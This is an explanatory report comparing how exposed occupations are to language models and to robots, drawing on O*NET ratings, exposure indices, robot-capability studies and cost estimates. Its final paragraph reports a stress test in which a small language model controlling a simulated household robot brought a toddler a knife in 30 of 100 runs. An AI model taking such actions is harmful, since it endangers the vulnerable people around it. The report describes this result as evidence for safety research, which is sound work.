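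The effect on jobs is less clear. Steele and Cruz also cite an analysis of nearly 22,000 firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs. Among firms that adopted AI, the third that spent the most on it increased their staff by 10.2% over two years, partly by adding entry-level jobs in sales and customer service. Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused so much growth, because even these firms spent only about $33 a month per employee on it. Firms that are growing for other reasons may also buy more software.

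People already use chatbots for a lot of tutoring, which also challenges the obstacle argument. The quality of the help may depend heavily on the model. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* compared ten models on 40 detailed work activities and found that they differed most on instructing and advising, and least on checking and record-keeping. The gap was widest for giving technical guidance to other staff. A language model judged the answers, so the gaps may partly reflect its bias toward certain kinds of explanation. Still, if better models improve tutors' explanations more than they improve stock records, progress in AI could raise the exposure of teaching and advising faster than that of some clerical work.

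People also use chatbots for company and comfort. Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends, when people ask for more emotional support. Requests for advice about sleep peak at around 5 a.m. Few counsellors are available then, and many of these users would probably not have called one. These conversations show that people accept some emotional help from a machine, but they are weak evidence that chatbots have replaced anyone's work.

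### Conversation and presence

Much of the disagreement about how exposed these activities are to AI comes from treating the words they involve and the person doing them as one thing. A language model can explain a prescription, write a lesson on fractions, draft an offer or draw up a rota, but it can't steady a patient who feels faint or keep thirty children at their desks. A chatbot may write a better offer than the sales manager, but the customer may still want the manager's assurance that the firm will honour it.

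These limits have different causes. Steadying a patient requires a body, so it depends more on progress in robotics than in language models. Noticing that a pupil has stopped listening requires sight and hearing, which a system with a camera and microphone could partly supply. A promise depends on who is accountable for it, which is as much a matter of law and custom as of technology. A low exposure score for "social" work can reflect any of these causes.

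In other cases, customers are paying partly for the presence of a person. A visit from a nurse may comfort a lonely patient even if the nurse says nothing that a chatbot couldn't say. LLM exposure takes into account whether recipients would care that a model had helped, so the score for such a visit depends partly on patients' attitudes. If patients became less bothered by AI help, the exposure of caring work would rise even if AI's abilities stayed the same.

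## Repetition, machine pacing and freedom to decide

Long before chatbots, economists expected machines to take over routine work, the kind a machine can do by following explicit rules. In the best-known version of this idea, Autor and colleagues (2003) divided routine work into manual tasks, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, and cognitive tasks, including much of the calculating and communicating that bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do.

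Machines had been replacing repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution, so computers only continued that trend. For routine cognitive work they reversed one. Nineteenth-century office technology had greatly increased the demand for clerks, whereas computers could process the information themselves. Autor and colleagues expressed the argument as a production function:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

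Output Q depends on routine labour R, computers C and non-routine labour N. R and C are added because a computer can replace a routine worker completely. Suppose β is 0.5, and R + C and N are both 100. Output is then 100, and one more unit of either input adds 0.50. If the price of computing falls from 0.50 to about 0.35, firms buy computers until R + C reaches about 200. Output rises to 141, and an extra unit of non-routine work now adds 0.71. Routine workers can't earn more than about 0.35 per unit, because a computer does the same work for that price.

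The American data from 1960 to 1998 mostly fitted this model. After 1970, work shifted away from routine tasks at every level of education, mainly in the industries that computerised fastest. The model explains an estimated 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

Work is routine in this sense if its rules can be written down, however often it is repeated. Autor and colleagues classed reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque as non-routine because nobody could write down rules for it, although a bank clerk might do it hundreds of times a day. AI systems that learn from examples don't need written rules, so the original reason for expecting routine work to be the most exposed doesn't apply to them. Repetition may still help them, because frequently repeated tasks produce many examples to learn from.

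### Two kinds of "dull" work

Yu also analysed the two parts of his Dull score separately. One part covers repetition and machine pacing. The other covers restricted discretion, which is high when workers have little freedom to decide. The table gives standardised coefficients from comparisons within job families, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Conditions | Weights | LLM exposure | AIOE |
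|---|---|---|---|
| All five Dull items | Equal | −0.243 (−0.354 to −0.131) | −0.478 (−0.671 to −0.284) |
| All five Dull items | Employment | −0.320 (−0.522 to −0.118) | −0.425 (−0.654 to −0.195) |
| Repetition and machine pacing | Equal | −0.102 (−0.233 to 0.028) | Interval below zero |
| Repetition and machine pacing | Employment | −0.121 (−0.242 to 0.001) | Interval below zero |
| Restricted discretion | Equal | −0.334 (−0.452 to −0.216) | Interval below zero |
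| Restricted discretion | Employment | −0.458 (−0.759 to −0.156) | Interval below zero |

Exposed occupations tend to score lower on restricted discretion, meaning that their workers have more freedom to decide. Within a job family, one standard deviation more LLM exposure goes with about a third of a standard deviation more freedom, on average. The routine-work hypothesis suggests the opposite, because a job in which workers set their own priorities is hard to reduce to rules.

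The LLM results are compatible with no association between repetition and exposure, though the employment-weighted interval only just includes zero. The AIOE results show a clearly negative association. The results may differ because AIOE gives high scores to jobs that require a lot of reasoning and verbal ability, which many repetitive office jobs don't require, while the LLM ratings also count simple clerical tasks as exposed.

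Yu describes the split as exploratory and didn't test whether the two LLM coefficients differ. The two parts overlap, with a correlation of 0.444, since repetitive jobs often allow little freedom. This overlap could account for all of the weak association between repetition and LLM exposure. If the same correlation held within job families, the lack of freedom in repetitive jobs would by itself produce a coefficient of about 0.444 × −0.334, or −0.15, which is more negative than the actual −0.102. Among jobs with equal freedom, repetition might then have almost no association with exposure, or even a slightly positive one. This calculation is rough because Yu reports the correlation across all occupations, not within families.

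Jobs with more freedom to decide are probably more exposed to AI because of the other work they involve. Managers, analysts and lawyers have a lot of discretion, and they also spend much of the day reading and writing. Many jobs with little discretion are physical. Yu adjusted only his composite index for physical demands, so some of the −0.334 may reflect the difference between desk work and physical work within an occupational family.

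Software can also affect workers' freedom to decide in occupations with low exposure scores. Yu cites research in hotels where an algorithm assigns rooms to the cleaners, which affects both their workload and their control over it. Software can set who cleans which room and when, even if a language model can't do the cleaning.

### What counts as repetition

The O*NET item on repeating the same tasks covers continuous, repetitive activities, with key entry as a physical example and checking entries in a ledger as a mental one. Both are office tasks, which seems to influence the answers. In Singulariki's *Importance of Repeating Same Tasks*, the average over 894 occupations is 3.26 out of 5. Ticket agents have the highest rating at 4.92, with bank tellers (4.72), proofreaders (4.67) and bookkeeping clerks (4.65) close behind. Dishwashers get only 1.89, although they wash one plate after another,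 and workers who sort farm produce get 2.03.

This item does not have a strong positive association with LLM exposure. Clerks are at the top and dishwashers at the bottom, which fits such an association, but law professors (1.83), clinical psychologists (1.84) and urban planners (1.64) are also near the bottom, and their jobs involve a great deal of text. Radiation therapists (4.68) are near the top, although they work with patients and machines.

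The other two items in Yu's repetition score cover time spent on repetitive motions and whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work. Machine pacing occurs mainly in factories, where LLM exposure is low. The score averages an item that is high in offices with one that is high in factories, so its relationship with LLM exposure is probably weak.

Comparing jobs within families doesn't remove the problem, because Yu's coefficient averages over families in which repetition may involve quite different work. Among health care practitioners, repetitive work may be scanning or treating patient after patient, as sonographers and radiation therapists do. In business and finance, it may be budget analysis, which has a rating of 4.60. Repetition could go with lower exposure in the first family and higher exposure in the second, but Yu gives no results for single families.

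### Data entry keyers and team assemblers

Data entry keyers and assembly workers are both standard examples of repetitive work, but their exposure to language models differs greatly. The ratings below come mainly from O*NET's *Data Entry Keyers* and *Team Assemblers*, with averages from Singulariki.

| Attribute or score | Data entry keyers | Team assemblers |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive motions "continually or almost continually" | 85% of respondents | 48% of respondents |
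| Repeating the same tasks (1 to 5) | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Machine pace "not important at all" | 65% of respondents | 39% of respondents |
| Processing information (importance, 0 to 100) | 88 | 52 |
| Working with computers (importance, 0 to 100) | 93 | 47 |
| Handling and moving objects (importance, 0 to 100) | 36 | 85 |
| LLM exposure | 0.89 | 0.2 |

Both jobs involve a lot of repetitive motion, but the keyers score much higher on repeating the same tasks, partly because team assemblers rotate through the stages of production. Machine pacing matters more in the assemblers' work. For this pair, one of Yu's items rises with exposure and another falls.

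Work activities better explain the gap in exposure between keyers and assemblers. Keyers work with information: they compare entries with source documents, correct errors and type in figures from bills and sales reports. Assemblers check parts, fit them together and pack the finished product. A chatbot can do little of this work beyond reading the work order or drafting the production report. Keyers disagree about whether a keyboard counts as an object. When O*NET asked them how much time they spend using their hands to handle or control objects, tools or controls, 46% answered continually and 47% answered never.

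The LLM exposure figure for keyers comes from Mouchel and colleagues, who reproduce the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and the figure for assemblers comes from Singulariki's *Team Assemblers*. The two sources may use different versions of those ratings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Assemblers also rank low on AIOE, at the 24th percentile, but they are at the 94th percentile on Frey and Osborne's 2013 score, with a probability of automation that rounds to 1. The ILO's 2025 index of generative AI puts the nearest international occupation at the 60th percentile, though the match between the two classifications is approximate.

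The more exposed job in this pair also has more freedom to decide, as in Yu's results. Assemblers rate their freedom at 4.0 out of 5. CareerFitter's *Data Entry Keyers*, a careers page that republishes O*NET ratings, gives keyers 88 out of 100, or about 4.5 on the same scale. That is surprisingly high for a job with such a narrow set of tasks. Keyers may be rating how little supervision they get rather than how many important choices they make.

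### A chat window or added software

Two jobs can have the same LLM exposure with very different mixtures of tasks that suit a language model alone and tasks that need added software, as in this illustration:

| Job | Share exposed to a model alone | Further share exposed with added software | LLM exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence clerk | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Operations manager | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

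Yu put the two shares into one statistical model as separate variables. For the Dull score, the coefficient on exposure to an AI model alone is 0.342 (0.216 to 0.467) higher than the coefficient on exposure that needs added software. An occupation that is one standard deviation higher than another on the first kind of exposure and one standard deviation lower on the second therefore has a predicted Dull score 0.342 of a standard deviation higher. The difference between the coefficients is smaller for the composite of all 21 conditions, at 0.208 (0.122 to 0.293).

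Clerical work is a plausible explanation, though Yu doesn't discuss it here. A clerk who turns notes into a standard letter works with text that fits in a chat window, while a manager with more discretion may need figures from several company systems before a model can help. Jobs whose tasks suit a plain chatbot would then be duller, on average, than jobs whose tasks need integrated software. Yu gives only the difference between the coefficients, so the result doesn't show that exposure to a model alone is itself associated with dull work. He also didn't split the Dull score for this test, so the difference could come from repetition, restricted discretion or both.

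Data entry itself fits this explanation less well. When Mouchel and colleagues had three newer models rate exposure, data entry scored between 39% and 52%, down from 89%. They attribute such reductions to work that depends on a firm's own systems or needs careful verification. A model can easily type a figure, but entering it in the right field of an insurer's database without mistakes may require software that the insurer has to build.

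### The 2018 prediction and later data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied part of the routine-work hypothesis to machine learning in their 2018 suitability score, which is higher for rule-based, low-stakes tasks. In Steele and Cruz's comparison, mechanical drafters and morticians have the two highest scores on this measure.

Steele and Cruz also compared the measures with the complexity of each job, using O*NET's ratings of how demanding its activities are. More complex jobs score slightly lower on suitability for machine learning, but higher on AIOE, LLM exposure and Steele and Cruz's own usage score. Conventional jobs, which include most routine office work, account for relatively few of the tasks that people automate with Claude or ChatGPT.

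One reason may be that ordinary software already does much of the rule-based work. An office with a program that totals its invoices, for example, has no reason to ask Claude to do it. Among data entry keyers, 72% describe their job as moderately or highly automated, compared with 39% of team assemblers.

Some clerical occupations nevertheless have very high observed exposure. The table shows seven of the ten highest, with the older LLM exposure scores and the average of Mouchel and colleagues' three newer ratings.

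| Occupation | Observed exposure | LLM exposure, 2023 | Newer ratings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 56.8% | 63.9% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 89.3% | 46.5% |
| Medical records specialists | 66.7% | 61.8% | 54.9% |
| Market research analysts | 64.8% | 52.5% | 79.2% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 63.6% | 87.5% | 63.7% |
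| Financial and investment analysts | 57.2% | 46.2% | 71.8% |

The most exposed jobs include both routine and analytical ones, so the data support the prediction about routine cognitive work but not the prediction that non-routine work would be safer. In the newer ratings, exposure falls for keyers and transcriptionists and rises for the two kinds of analyst. These are too few occupations to establish a general trend, and the models' input included each job's repetition rating, which may have influenced their exposure ratings.

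Repetition is also a poor guide to whether people delegate a task to AI or work on it with AI. General office clerks and editors have similar ratings for repeating the same tasks, 4.2 and 4.0. But in Singulariki's analysis of Anthropic's data, people work with Claude rather than delegate to it in 36.5% of the conversations linked to clerks' tasks and 68.2% of those linked to editors' tasks. Although editing may be repetitive, each text requires new judgements, and the editor often has to approve the changes.

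The evidence on low stakes is weaker. Keyers are far more exposed than assemblers, yet they report more serious consequences from an uncorrected mistake (an average of about 3.1 out of 5, versus 2.3). This compares only two jobs, and high stakes may affect who has to approve the work more than whether a model can do it. Steele and Cruz consider it an open question how far society will insist on human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

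## Measures of exposure to robots

Most exposure scores leave out robots, so a roofer's low score reflects exposure to software only. Two studies from autumn 2026 score exposure to robots directly. On these measures, equipment control and manual dexterity are mostly associated with higher exposure, and writing, teaching and selling with lower exposure. This reversal of the pattern in software scores is least certain for fine handwork and repair, which today's robots do poorly.

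### Sixteen capabilities and 52 abilities

Sartor and colleagues adapt the AIOE formula to robots. They used a language model to extract robot capabilities from 78 research papers, industry reports and standards documents, and merge them into 16. Four concern handling objects: grasping, fine manipulation within the hand, using tools, and dealing with soft or irregular things. Others include moving over the ground, planning a route, sensing force, talking to people and helping people physically.

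Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated how closely each capability is related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 to 4. It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, five times from the viewpoint of each of four professions (robotics engineer, occupational therapist, industrial engineer and safety inspector). Sartor and colleagues divided the average rating by 4 to get a value X between 0 and 1. Adding up the 16 values of X for an ability gives its link to robots, R, and a weighted average of the links gives the occupation's score, S:

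R = ΣX

S = Σ(R·w) / Σw, where w = (importance / 5) × (level / 7)

R can therefore run from 0 to 16. Sartor and colleagues standardised the scores of 774 occupations, and the standardised scores range from −2.38 to 2.11. They prompted the model to assume that the robot already has the capability and to disregard cost, reliability and regulation, so they describe the result as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work.

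| Ability | Link to robots (R) |
|---|---|
| Spatial orientation | 11.75 |
| Depth perception | 8.35 |
| Control precision (adjusting a machine's or vehicle's controls exactly) | 7.39 |
| Manual dexterity | 7.00 |
| Deductive reasoning | 5.75 |
| Finger dexterity | 4.51 |
| *Average of all 52 abilities* | *4.2* |
| Static strength | 3.51 |
| Stamina; trunk strength | 2.08 |
| Oral expression | 1.54 |
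| Written comprehension | 1.06 |
| Written expression | 0.31 |

### Why dexterity changes sign

As with AIOE, requiring more of an ability raises a job's score only if its link is above the job's current score. Manual dexterity and control precision raise the score of most jobs because their links are far above the average of 4.2, while reading, writing and speaking lower it because their links are far below that average.

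The bookkeeper and the furniture mover from the earlier AIOE illustration show the difference. The table uses the same invented ability weights for them, but the robot links are real.

| | Bookkeeper | Furniture mover |
|---|---|---|
| Robot score | 2.45 | 3.95 |
| With one more point of manual dexterity | 2.87 | 4.22 |
| With one more point of trunk strength | 2.42 | 3.78 |
| With one more point of written comprehension | 2.33 | 3.68 |

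On AIOE, extra dexterity lowered the bookkeeper's score and barely changed the mover's. Here it raises both, while extra written comprehension lowers both.

Trunk strength also lowers both scores, so not every physical ability raises them. The model gave stamina and trunk strength only weak links to robot capabilities, perhaps because motors don't tire. As a result, dancers and fitness trainers score lower than they would if all bodily abilities counted equally. Finger dexterity's link of 4.51 is only just above the average, so in a job that already scores above 4.51, more finger dexterity would slightly reduce the score. Across occupations, it probably still correlates positively with robot exposure, because jobs that need nimble fingers often need steady hands and manual dexterity too.

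Mental abilities vary just as much in how strongly they are linked to robots. Deductive reasoning has an above-average link because robots have to plan. Professors therefore score low mainly because their jobs involve so much reading, writing and speaking.

Manual dexterity scores higher than oral expression partly because Sartor and colleagues list four handling capabilities but only one for communicating with people. Manual dexterity has the maximum value of 1 for all four handling capabilities, which supply 4 of its 7 points. Oral expression also has the maximum value for communicating with people, but the other 15 capabilities add only 0.54. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a robot that talks is harder to build than one that grasps.

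To test this choice, Sartor and colleagues averaged the capabilities within eight broader domains, so that handling objects counted once instead of four times. Dexterity's link fell from 7.00 out of 16 to 2.67 out of 8, or from 44% of the maximum to 33%. But the old and new rankings of occupations had a correlation of 0.95, so the choice affects the size of the links much more than the order of the occupations.

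### How far to trust the ratings

A second language model, Qwen3-14B, repeated all the ratings. Its ratings of individual pairs correlated at 0.81 with the first model's, and the resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.98. Seven people also rated 50 of the pairs without seeing the model's answers. Their average ratings correlated at 0.76 with the model's, but they rated 82% of the pairs as more closely related than the model did. Sartor and colleagues conclude that the scores are reliable as a ranking but not as absolute levels of exposure. "Upper bound" is therefore a loose description, because a standardised score doesn't measure what share of a job a robot could do.

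Sartor and colleagues also tried a crude alternative that gives the 19 abilities concerning strength or movement a link of 1 and all the others 0. This version uses no data on robot capabilities, yet its ranking of occupations has a correlation of 0.93 with the full measure, which makes the 0.98 less impressive. Almost any set of ratings that separates bodily from mental abilities would produce a similar order. The positive sign for dexterity therefore reflects how O*NET describes jobs more than what robots can do. The detailed ratings matter mainly for unusual jobs such as airline pilots and air traffic controllers, who score higher on the full measure because they depend on spatial orientation and depth perception.

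Handling objects contributes more to the ranking than any other domain. When its four capabilities are removed, the average occupation moves 11.6 percentile points, and 36% of the occupations in the most exposed tenth drop out of that group. Removing any one of the 16 capabilities moves the average occupation by at most 2.5 points.

### Job families in nearly the opposite order

Sartor and colleagues compared their measure with AIOE on the 682 occupations that have both scores. Across the 22 job families, the rank correlation is −0.93.

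| Job family | Robotics exposure | AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Health care practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Health care support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
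| Architecture and engineering | −0.24 | 0.82 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sales | −1.00 | 0.62 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |
| Education and library | −1.45 | 1.02 |

The occupations at the top and bottom of the ranking fit the positive sign for operating equipment and the negative sign for working with people. Of the 20 occupations most exposed to robots, 14 mainly involve operating a machine or vehicle, such as a pile driver, crane, dredge, sewing machine or bus. Of the 20 least exposed, 18 are types of college teacher, and the other two are telemarketers and door-to-door sellers. Telemarketers rank near the bottom for exposure to robots but near the top for exposure to language models, because their work consists almost entirely of talking.

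The correlations with schooling and pay also reverse. Robotics exposure has a rank correlation of −0.71 with the education a job requires and −0.42 with its median wage.

Some of this mirror image is arithmetic. Both measures are weighted averages over the same 52 abilities, so a job that puts more weight on bodily abilities must put proportionally less on the others. Suppose that bodily abilities have a robot link of 6 and an AI link of 0.2, and that all other abilities have links of 3 and 0.8. If a job gives a share p of its weight to bodily abilities, its scores are:

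robot score = 3 + 3p

AI score = 0.8 − 0.6p

Each increase in p raises one score and lowers the other, so the correlation between the scores is exactly −1 for any set of jobs. The real links vary within each group, so exceptions are possible, but two measures built this way will nearly always rank jobs in roughly opposite orders.

The same arithmetic helps explain health care practitioners, who are close to average on both measures. A nurse lifts patients and changes dressings but also writes notes and explains treatments, so p is near the middle, and a moderate share of the work may be open to each technology. The average also covers very different jobs, including dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists, whose work is precise and manual and who have high robotics exposure. Engineers are a milder exception, with high AIOE but robotics exposure only a little below average. Care workers have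 average exposure to robots but below-average exposure to AI.

### What robots have already demonstrated

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, bases its measure on robots that have already been demonstrated rather than on assumed capabilities. It defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes driverless cars. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff used a language model to rate whether demonstrated robots could perform each physical task in O*NET, then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes.

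The Korean journalist 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that the study's ratings distinguish three kinds of tasks: those robots can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines; those they can do in fairly orderly places, such as warehouses; and those they can do in unpredictable places, such as roads.

| Kind of work | Share of US working time |
|---|---|
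| All physical tasks | 46% |
| Physical tasks that robots can do in some setting | 34% |
| Tasks exposed to robots or language models | About 80% |

Robots can do about three quarters of physical work, though mostly in limited settings. The physical work they can't do takes up 12% of working time. If language models can't do it either, it makes up more than half of the 20% of working time exposed to neither technology. Anthropic describes the unexposed work as either highly interpersonal or dependent on physical skills that robots lack.

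Driving and warehouse jobs score high on this index, and nursing and general repair score low. Workers in exposed jobs are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, as they are under Sartor and colleagues' measure. The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.78 across 774 occupations and 0.87 across job families. Webb's patent score for robots correlates with each of them nearly as strongly.

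The measures disagree most about skilled manual work. Dentists and oral surgeons score high on the upper bound but near zero on Anthropic's index, because no robot has been shown to do most of their work. Bank tellers and casino cashiers show the opposite pattern, presumably because machines that count and dispense cash already exist. As with dentists, the installation and repair family scores high on the upper bound (0.92), but present-day robots can do little of a general repairer's job even in highly controlled surroundings. The positive association with exposure is therefore partly a prediction about future robots for dexterity and troubleshooting, though it already holds for driving and moving goods.

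Demonstrations are also a lenient test of what a robot can do. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Such videos could inflate the 34%, especially for showy handling tasks, which companies like to film.

Accounting for cost reduces the figure much further. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. According to 최, packing is one of the occupations where robots can compete on cost, because they can do 97% of the work. They can't compete in welding. A robot with a camera can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the result, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. The mix of tasks in a job can therefore matter more than whether a robot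 can do the main one.

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. At that rate, the cost-competitive share would reach 10% in 40 years, when robots would cost about 30% of today's price (0.97^40). A 20% price cut, which would take about seven years, would raise the share only to 0.8%.

Capabilities have also grown slowly. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. If that pace continued, the share of physical work that robots can't do would fall from 26% to about 21% in ten years. Progress may well be faster now that robot makers use large pretrained models. Cheaper hardware would change the cost estimates.

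Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell in jobs more exposed to robots, relative to other jobs. This is consistent with robots replacing some workers, but many of the more exposed jobs were factory jobs that also faced competition from imports and simpler machines.

### Dexterous work in unfamiliar places

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February 2026 review for the research organisation Epoch AI, assessed what autonomous robots could do. It judged robots on 14 specific tasks by their reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether the robot still succeeds with new objects or in a new place. It excluded the many factory robots that follow a fixed script.

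| Stage | Handling objects | Moving around |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals | |
| Severe limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot use | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
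| Full commercial use | Picking items in a warehouse | Underwater inspection |

Robots were doing all three navigation tasks in commercial use or pilots, compared with one of the 11 handling tasks. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. These findings support the high robot scores for drivers more than those for sewing workers or repairers.

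Even within handling, a robot's success depends on more than how much dexterity the task requires. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks up thousands of kinds of goods, from books to bags of sweets, at close to human speed, but its surroundings never change and it can call a person when it gets stuck. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels at a commercial laundry in three months. Robots from Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, succeeded 95% of the time when folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. The company's robot could also turn a key in a lock at about a fifth of human speed, but it was probably trained on those particular locks, and no demonstration showed it opening others.

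Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. A warehouse doesn't need it because the owner can arrange the building around the robot, but a home or building site does. In Sartor and colleagues' measure, construction has the highest average robotics exposure of any occupational family, yet the robots used there are mostly specialised machines for single steps such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying. O*NET's abilities describe the movements of a bricklayer's hands but not how often the site changes, so a score built on abilities can't account for it.

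Robots have improved since that review. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had general-purpose language models directly control a simulated robot arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, but did far better when supervising a separate model trained to move the arm. By December, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, cited studies in which Astra, a general-purpose model not built for robots, beat the best specialised robot models at handling objects.

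If general-purpose models become good at controlling robots, the distinction between exposure to LLMs and exposure to robots will weaken. Raters put physical tasks in the lowest class of LLM exposure because a chatbot can't do them, but a language model connected to a robot arm could do some of them. The negative relationship between dexterity and LLM exposure would then depend on whether raters treat the arm like software built around the model or as a separate machine.

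### Why hazards may attract robots

For years, robotics engineers have looked for possible uses of robots in dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, according to *What Makes a Job Dull, Dirty, or Dangerous?* (2026).

Hazards probably correlate positively with robotics exposure, though Sartor and colleagues don't report that correlation. Their 20 most exposed occupations include tree fallers, fishing workers, crane operators and miners. But their formula contains no hazard ratings, so any association arises because dangerous jobs also tend to need bodily abilities. Yu found that physical demands account for most of the negative association between poor working conditions and LLM exposure. They may also account for much of any positive association between poor working conditions and robotics exposure.

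Danger can give an employer another reason to buy a robot, because protecting a worker costs money. The following figures for inspecting a room and the inside of a boiler are illustrative.

| Cost of one inspection | Ordinary room | Inside of a boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's time | $200 | $200 |
| Ventilation, protective equipment and a rescuer on standby | $0 | $900 |
| **Total for a person** | **$200** | **$1,100** |
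| **Robot** | **$700** | **$700** |

An inspection robot is too expensive to use in an ordinary room, but the same robot at the same price is cheaper than sending a person into a hazardous boiler. A language model that drafts the inspection report saves half an hour in either case, because nobody writes the report inside the boiler. The hazard therefore strengthens the case for using the robot but not the language model. For the language model, the hazard only indicates that much of the job takes place away from a desk.

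Several of the uses that Rivière and Denain describe fit this reasoning. Drones inspect boilers, cooling towers and mine shafts. Autonomous underwater vehicles survey pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, in place of divers or remotely operated craft. One manufacturer reports savings of up to 75% on some tasks. Mining companies run thousands of driverless haulage trucks. These cases don't isolate the effect of danger, since the sites are often remote as well. A mine may automate its trucks because few drivers want to live nearby.

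Nearly all these robots travel, carry things or take pictures. The review's underwater task explicitly excludes handling anything, so a diver may still have to repair a damaged pipe that a robot finds. Hazards therefore seem to increase the use of robots mainly in inspection and transport, and less in dangerous jobs that also require skilled manual work in changing surroundings, such as roofing.

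A job's exposure to robots also depends on the kind of hazard involved. Heat, depth, bad air and radiation can harm a person at levels that a suitably built machine can withstand, whereas loose rubble and collapsing structures obstruct both. Danger to other people makes a job less suitable for robots, because the robot itself may cause the harm. Vulcan, for example, operates in an area that people don't enter. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues put Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 in charge of a simulated household robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. They designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to normal use, but an employer in nursing or childcare would have to rule out such mistakes before a robot could work there alone.
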